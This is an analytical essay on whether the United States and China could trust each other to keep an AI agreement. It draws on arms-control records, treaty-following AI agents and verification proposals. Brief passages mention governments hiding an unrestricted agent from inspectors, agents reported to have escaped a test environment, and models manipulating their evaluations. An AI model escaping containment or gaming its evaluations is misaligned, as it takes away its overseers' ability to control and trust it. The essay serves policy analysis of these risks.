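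One reply is to raise the stakes in stages, so that neither side ever risks much more than it did when the other last kept its word. How well this works depends on how fast the stakes rise. Suppose an opportunist has a discount factor of 0.9, as in the earlier examples, and can cheat once for a gain equal to the current stakes. It will wait if the stakes grow by more than about 11 percent a year. If they double each year, they rise from 1 to more than 30 in five years, but the opportunist complies until the end, when cheating gains it the most. If they grow by 10 percent a year, it cheats at the start, when it can do little harm, but honest partners need about 36 years to reach 30.

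Real opportunists are less patient and less certain of getting a second chance, so faster schedules may still expose some of them. If a technology could become decisive within a few years, a rival has little time for either schedule.

Another reply is to choose steps that make later cheating harder. A state that destroys its missiles or sends its tanks home needs time to rebuild them or bring them back, even if it made the concession in bad faith. Its rival gains some safety without having to judge the state's motives. Osgood himself moved in this direction. His 1980 version of GRIT, Bidgood notes, had ten criteria and put much more emphasis on protecting the state that moves first.

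### Can a government bind its successors?

A trustworthy leader can still lose office. Gorbachev worried in 1987 that Reagan was too weak at home to deliver an agreement on strategic weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union did not sign START until 1991, under Bush. So a rival may want a promise that the next government will find hard to abandon.

Legislative ratification helps by showing that support for a treaty extends beyond the leader who negotiated it and by giving legislators a reason to defend what they approved. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. But presidents left the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties without asking the Senate to vote again. Congress had required 120 days' warning before the United States gave notice of leaving Open Skies, but the Trump administration disregarded the law as unconstitutional. In 2023,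 Congress went further and barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. A future president could make the same constitutional objection to that law.

Domestic law can bind people whom a treaty does not bind directly. A 1998 American law makes it a crime to develop or possess chemical weapons, so a government that wanted to restart a programme would have to change the law or ask its employees to break it. But the same law lets the president refuse an international inspection on national security grounds. Such laws also depend on courts and legislatures that can resist the leader. Russia's parliament voted unanimously in 2023 to cancel the country's ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty after Putin suggested it.

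### AI agents that follow treaties

Governments may soon delegate much of their work to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Treaty-Following AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building these agents to obey their government's instructions except where obeying would violate a designated treaty. For example, an agent would refuse an official's order to attack another country's power grid if the treaty prohibited such attacks.

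In principle, this would let a state commit itself in advance instead of asking rivals to trust each new leader. It might also help with promises to share the benefits of AI, which a country could be tempted to break once it was far ahead. The agents would apply the treaty in every task, so rivals might not need to monitor each instruction.

The paper acknowledges serious technical, legal and political obstacles. Engineers would have to make agents follow a treaty reliably in situations its drafters never imagined. States would have to settle how the agents should interpret disputed wording and whether a government is responsible for what the agents do. The paper suggests that agents could apply the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation, or that a treaty could set its own rules and create a body to settle disputes. It leaves the question of agents run by private companies to later work.

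Rivals would still have to check that a government was using the agents it had promised to use. It could show inspectors a treaty-following agent and secretly run another without the restriction, or retrain the first one after the inspectors left. Ruling this out would require access to the computers and software that states most want to protect. If the treaty had an ordinary withdrawal clause, a new government could also withdraw from it and then lawfully order its agents to do what the treaty had prohibited.

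## What do the American and Chinese records imply for an AI agreement?

No treaty limits the AI systems that the United States and China may build, and the two governments have only begun to discuss the risks. Both have long records under other agreements, and critics in each country cite the rival's record to argue that its promises about AI would be unreliable.

### Where do the talks stand?

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China in the Biden White House and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the United States sent technical experts who explained the risks they thought both countries shared, while China sent diplomats who complained about American controls on chip exports. This is only the American side's account. That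 November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to check this.

Official talks then lapsed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to restart them. China announced this as a formal result of the summit, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* pointed out that Washington had issued no parallel statement. Both governments used the phrase "strategic stability" after the meeting, but Liu's *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* found that they meant different things by it.

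On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese vice premier He Lifeng that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later, the governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Their announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, although the White House used "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

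Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed not to let AI carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The official Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has Xi calling for AI to remain under human control but contains nothing about military operations. Trump said that he and Xi thought guardrails for AI were good (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). At the same gathering, he opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

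The governments had promised another round of the AI dialogue in November, but reports of the Shenzhen meeting describe no separate round. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

A state can build a record of keeping its promises only if both sides understand those promises the same way. If China lets an AI system launch a major operation, Washington may say that China broke the promise Xi made in Shenzhen, and Beijing can reply that he made no such promise.

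### What do American sceptics argue?

McGuire wrote before the May summit that China has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments, but he named no cases. He gave more weight to China's incentives. He estimated that China was about eight months behind the United States in AI and said it thought it could catch up. He therefore expected that China would use safety talks to seek access to American chips and would probably break any agreement that slowed it down. He wanted Washington to tighten export controls until the American lead grew to 18 or 24 months. He argued that China would then want limits on American AI and would keep its own commitments because it feared detection and reprisal.

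If a large American lead would make China comply, China's past record does not matter much, because the same government would behave differently under different pressure. McGuire's plan also creates a problem for China, because a United States two years ahead would have less reason to accept limits, and China would have little power to punish it for breaking them.

*AI Dialogue with China*, a paper from the Washington think tank R Street, advises the US government to talk to China but sign nothing. It bases this advice on two cases, Japan's departure from the naval treaties and the secret Soviet biological weapons programme. It argues that in both cases the states that kept their word fell behind the one that did not.

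Neither case involves China, so the argument would apply to a treaty with any rival. The naval case is weaker than R Street suggests. Japan gave two years' notice, and under the Washington treaty's terms, Japan's withdrawal ended the limits for everyone. The other powers had lost some time by designing ships to fit the treaty, but they were free to build once it expired. R Street's stronger point is that AI has no equivalent of a ship's tonnage. Inspectors may be able to count chips, but two laboratories with the same number of chips can produce systems of very different ability.

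R Street praised the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow because it helped in crises without limiting either side's weapons. But the hotline and the partial test ban both came out of the 1963 thaw, so in that case the two governments agreed to limits as well as communication.

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, is just as suspicious of China but draws a different conclusion. He told ABC News in June that he did not trust China "at all", according to Good Morning America's *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026). He guessed that if China had built Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds software flaws, it would have used the model to attack the United States. Yet he said governments and companies should at least try for a pause in AI development, provided every important developer joined, including those in rival countries, and others could verify it.

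Amodei distrusts China because of what he thinks it would do with a powerful system, and he cited no broken treaty. His position is consistent, because a government needs verification most when it does not trust the other side. But Beijing can easily dismiss his proposal because he runs one of the companies in the race and has called for tighter controls on China's access to chips.

### How well has China kept its promises?

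Before the 1990s, China exported dangerous technology. US officials concluded that China gave Pakistan the design of a nuclear weapon in the early 1980s, and the weapon drawings that Libya later bought from Abdul Qadeer Khan also appear to have come from China. China also sold Saudi Arabia missiles with a range of more than 2,500 kilometres. It had not yet joined the NPT or promised to limit its missile sales, so these exports are good evidence of its policy at the time but not of whether it keeps agreements.

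China joined the NPT in March 1992. In 1994 and 1995, a Chinese state company sold Khan's laboratory about 5,000 ring magnets for centrifuges that enrich uranium. The NPT forbids members to supply such equipment to a plant without safeguards, so the sale probably violated the treaty. The United States found no proof that senior Chinese leaders had known of the sale, and it imposed no sanctions. In May 1996, China promised not to help any nuclear plant outside IAEA safeguards. The next year it promised the United States not to start new nuclear projects in Iran, and it seems to have kept that promise.

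China's record on missile exports is worse. In early 1992, China told the United States that it would follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement that restricts exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The United States imposed sanctions in 1993 over shipments to Pakistan related to the M-11, a missile that China said had too short a range to be covered. China made a clearer promise in 1994 and a broader one in November 2000. Ten months later, the United States sanctioned another Chinese company for supplying Pakistan's missile programme.

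China did shift its exports largely from complete missiles to parts and materials, and in 2002 it published rules to control such exports. But American officials still accuse Chinese firms of supplying missile programmes in Iran and Pakistan. It is often unclear whether the Chinese government approved these sales, failed to notice them or chose not to investigate.

This part of the record is probably the most relevant to AI, because an AI agreement would also require governments to control companies that profit from breaking the rules. The two governments already have a similar dispute. In September, the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American AI models, probably with their government's knowledge, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry defended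 the practice as normal in the industry. No agreement forbids the practice, but under a treaty each government would have to answer for what its laboratories did.

The nuclear test ban was a harder promise for China to keep than most. When China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996, it had conducted 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000, so a permanent ban would preserve a large American advantage in knowledge from testing. Neither country has ratified the treaty, but both say they have stopped testing. If China has really refrained for thirty years, it has kept a fairly demanding commitment.

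The United States says it has not. In February 2026, Under Secretary of State DiNanno alleged that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and had hidden it by "decoupling", or setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. In a 1966 American experiment in a salt dome, a cavity weakened the seismic signal about seventyfold. A similar cavity could make a 350-tonne explosion look like a 5-tonne one, and the treaty's monitoring network can reliably detect only explosions of roughly 500 tonnes or more.

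The organisation that runs the network said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, on the day in question. It could not determine their cause from those data. China called the allegation groundless and accused Washington of looking for an excuse to resume its own tests. The German researchers Rombach and Wirth treat the charge as unconfirmed in *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*.

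The Arms Control Association reports that officials from the two countries have met quietly this year to discuss it. The United States has also blown up a tunnel with ordinary explosives to learn how to recognise a muffled test, according to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026). In October, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing for each side to visit the other's nuclear sites. Visits to the Chinese test site might not settle what happened in 2020, but they would make a future test riskier to hide. Until there is better evidence, the most informative part of China's arms control record could count either for or against China.

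China's promise on commercial hacking held for a while. In September 2015, Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. In June 2016, the security firm FireEye reported that break-ins by the China-based groups it tracked had fallen from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, before the agreement, and Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and punishing corruption during this period. In late 2018, during Trump's first trade war, a senior National Security Agency official said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed, which China denied. The episode suggests that a promise backed by a threat of sanctions can help to reduce cheating, but that the effect may not survive an unrelated dispute.

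China's trade record is also mixed. It usually changed a specific law or tariff after losing a case at the World Trade Organization, but American officials complain that it kept the subsidies and informal pressure on foreign firms that its membership was supposed to end. In January 2020, it promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years. The economist Chad Bown calculated that it bought only 57 percent of the total it had committed to, which was less than it had bought before the trade war. The pandemic explains some of the shortfall, but the targets were also unrealistic.

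China has a poor record of keeping its missile promises and some of its trade promises, but its overall record is mixed. It improved its nuclear export policy, and it has allowed hundreds of international inspections of its chemical industry since 1997. Many of the disputed promises were informal and vague. An American negotiator could reasonably conclude that China keeps precise commitments better than loose ones, and that its government needs a strong reason to police its companies.

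### Why does China doubt American promises?

Chinese officials reply that the United States leaves agreements when they become inconvenient. They cite its withdrawals from the ABM Treaty, the Iran nuclear deal, the INF Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty and the Paris climate agreement, among others.

China was a party to two of the agreements that the United States left. It helped negotiate the Iran deal, and it joined the Paris Agreement together with the United States in September 2016, after Obama and Xi had spent two years building support for it. The United States left Paris in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Schmidt found that leaving a treaty mainly affects a state's relations with the treaty's other members. If that holds here, the Iran and Paris exits should have hurt American credibility in Beijing more than the exit from Open Skies, which China never joined.

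China never belonged to the INF Treaty, but the American exit affected it. American officials had complained that the treaty stopped them from matching China's missiles in Asia. A launcher that the United States took to the Philippines in 2024 can fire missiles the treaty would have banned. Washington had a good legal case for leaving because Russia had broken the treaty, but a Chinese planner would still notice that leaving gave the United States more freedom to aim missiles at China.

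The American promise that matters most to Beijing concerns Taiwan. In a joint communiqué of August 1982, the United States said it intended to reduce its arms sales to the island gradually. Ronald Reagan privately recorded that the reduction depended on China's commitment to a peaceful solution. In 1992, George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan, which China considered a plain breach. Within months there were reports that China had shipped M-11 missiles to Pakistan, and some analysts suspected it was retaliating. If they were right, the sale and the shipments belong to a single dispute in which each country accuses the other of breaking a promise.

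The dispute still hinders arms control. According to the Arms Control Association, China declined to continue nuclear talks after a November 2023 meeting because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

Chinese leaders also suspect that arms control protects whoever is ahead. McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers defend their advantages, and have argued that concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. China has more than 600 nuclear warheads and the United States more than 5,000, according to Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). By one estimate, China has about a seventh of America's AI computing power. A freeze at current levels would leave China behind in both warheads and computing power, even if the United States never cheated.

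Chinese state media denounced Amodei's call in September to slow AI development as a ploy to hold China back. That suspicion doesn't depend on whether the United States has kept its agreements, so a better American record would not remove it. The suspicion might weaken as China catches up. An adviser to the Chinese government said in September that Beijing might no longer insist on discussing chips whenever it discusses AI, because Chinese laboratories had released a series of impressive models since April.

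American policy can also change while the same president is in office. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The new restrictions broke no treaty, and Washington had kept chip controls out of the AI talks from the beginning, but Beijing regards chips as the most important part of the subject.

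In Shenzhen, Trump assured Xi that there would be no problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xi has reason to take that condition literally, because Trump must leave office in January 2029 and his party has just lost Congress, so he could not get a treaty through the Senate without Democratic votes.

An American could argue that the United States usually leaves agreements openly, while China is accused of breaking them in secret. China has seldom left an arms treaty, but it has accepted few that limit the weapons it most wants, so its record is weak evidence that it would stay in one that did. Washington and Beijing have never had a bilateral treaty limiting their arsenals, so neither has seen how the other behaves under one.

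### What if the winner takes everything?

Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown in September because he wanted to keep the American lead, saying "Whoever wins AI wins". An American or Chinese leader who believes this has a strong reason to break or leave an agreement that might make their country lose the race. A Chinese negotiator could learn more about how Washington would treat an AI pact from that statement than from how it treated the ABM Treaty.

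Under the earlier formula for the confidence threshold, the argument over records may matter little. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the other country would keep an AI agreement, and an optimist puts the chance at 85 percent. The table uses the same invented values as before, with mutual restraint worth 4, cheating alone worth 3, and mutual cheating worth 1. The last column adds the earlier assumption that cheating by either side lowers both sides' payoffs by a further 20, for example because they lose control of what they build.

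| Estimated chance that the other side complies | Largest loss worth risking, without a shared danger | Largest loss worth risking, with a shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (sceptic) | 0.5 | 30.5 |
| 85% (optimist) | 4.7 | 118 |

Without a shared danger, the sceptic and the optimist disagree about signing only if the loss from being cheated would be between 0.5 and 4.7. If they expect a loss of 20, both refuse, but both sign if there is also a shared danger. Changing their beliefs about the technology affects the decision far more than changing their beliefs about the other country's honesty.

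A leader who thinks the winner of an AI race takes everything may prefer winning alone to mutual restraint. Such a leader would not accept limits even if they were certain the other side would comply.

Both governments do seem to see some danger in AI. A Chinese internet regulator warned in September of "extreme loss of control", after OpenAI revealed that thousands of its agents had escaped a test environment. Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI, has said that models should not keep improving themselves without human involvement. But Chinese officials regard the United States as the main source of AI threats, and many American officials say the same about China. A government that fears its rival's AI more than its own has a reason to want the rival restrained, but not to restrain itself.

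### Can a pact work without trust?

Shlomit Wagman (2026), a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, proposes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs and how to respond to them. The signs could include AI systems carrying out a fast-growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations, or unusual jumps in the use of computing power. If a dangerous ability were approaching faster than the safeguards against it, developers would slow or pause specified work. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that complying makes strategic sense.

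Her proposal avoids a permanent limit on the pace of AI, which neither government is likely to accept. But it would require the most from each side when its developers were closest to a major advance, and the temptation to hide a warning sign was therefore greatest. Some signs would also be visible only inside a company. Outsiders may notice a surge in electricity use, but they cannot easily see how much of a laboratory's research its own models are doing.

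Wagman formerly chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets rules against money laundering. Its members, including the United States and China, assess one another, and it publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Banks treat those countries as riskier, which gives governments a reason to improve even if they trust no one. The lists have mostly named smaller economies, though. Assessors failed the United States in 2016 on its rules for identifying the real owners of companies, but it never appeared on a list. A similar body for AI would have to be able to put this pressure on its two most powerful members, the United States and China.

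The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, has looked at what the two countries could check. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of twelve that includes Chinese and Western researchers, propose turning broad aims into concrete claims that others can test. For example, an inspector could test the claim "this data centre did not train a model above the agreed size", but "we develop AI safely" is too vague. They discuss verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and note that some of these methods are much less mature than others. They also want the two countries to develop the tools in a way both can trust, since neither would rely on a device that the other had built alone.

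It is mildly encouraging that researchers from both countries could write such a paper together, but they do not speak for their governments. American officials are wary of unofficial meetings of this kind and allege that China sends spies to them. The governments themselves have cooperated a little on dangerous technology. In 2017 and 2018, they helped Ghana and Nigeria convert Chinese-built research reactors so that they no longer ran on weapons-grade uranium, and China took the old fuel back. The United States and China both wanted the uranium out of other people's reach, and each could see whether the work had been done.

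The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, published a much more ambitious draft agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop anyone from training models with computing power above a fixed limit, set below what leading companies already use. Members would gather advanced chips in monitored data centres and restrict some research.

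MIRI believes the shared danger is enormous. If only one government came to share that belief, the other would have a strong reason to sign and cheat, and monitoring would have to detect the cheating. No earlier agreement between the two countries has demanded nearly as much, so neither country's record gives a reliable estimate of whether it would keep this one.

The governments have so far chosen much more limited measures. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classifies the dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental conflict. They don't limit anyone's research, change the balance of AI power, or provide for verification or enforcement. Lonergan therefore thinks it is a mistake to judge them as arms control.

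The part of each country's record most relevant to the incident channel is how it has handled communication during crises, and both have withheld it from rivals that offended them. China cancelled several military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The United States broke off its dialogue with Russia on strategic stability after the invasion of Ukraine.

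At their September summit, the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Routine messages through the AI channel would show that it works, but a government would learn more from a warning that harmed the sender's interests. For example, if an American company lost control of a model, the White House might tell Beijing before the press found out, or China might admit that one of its systems had caused damage abroad.
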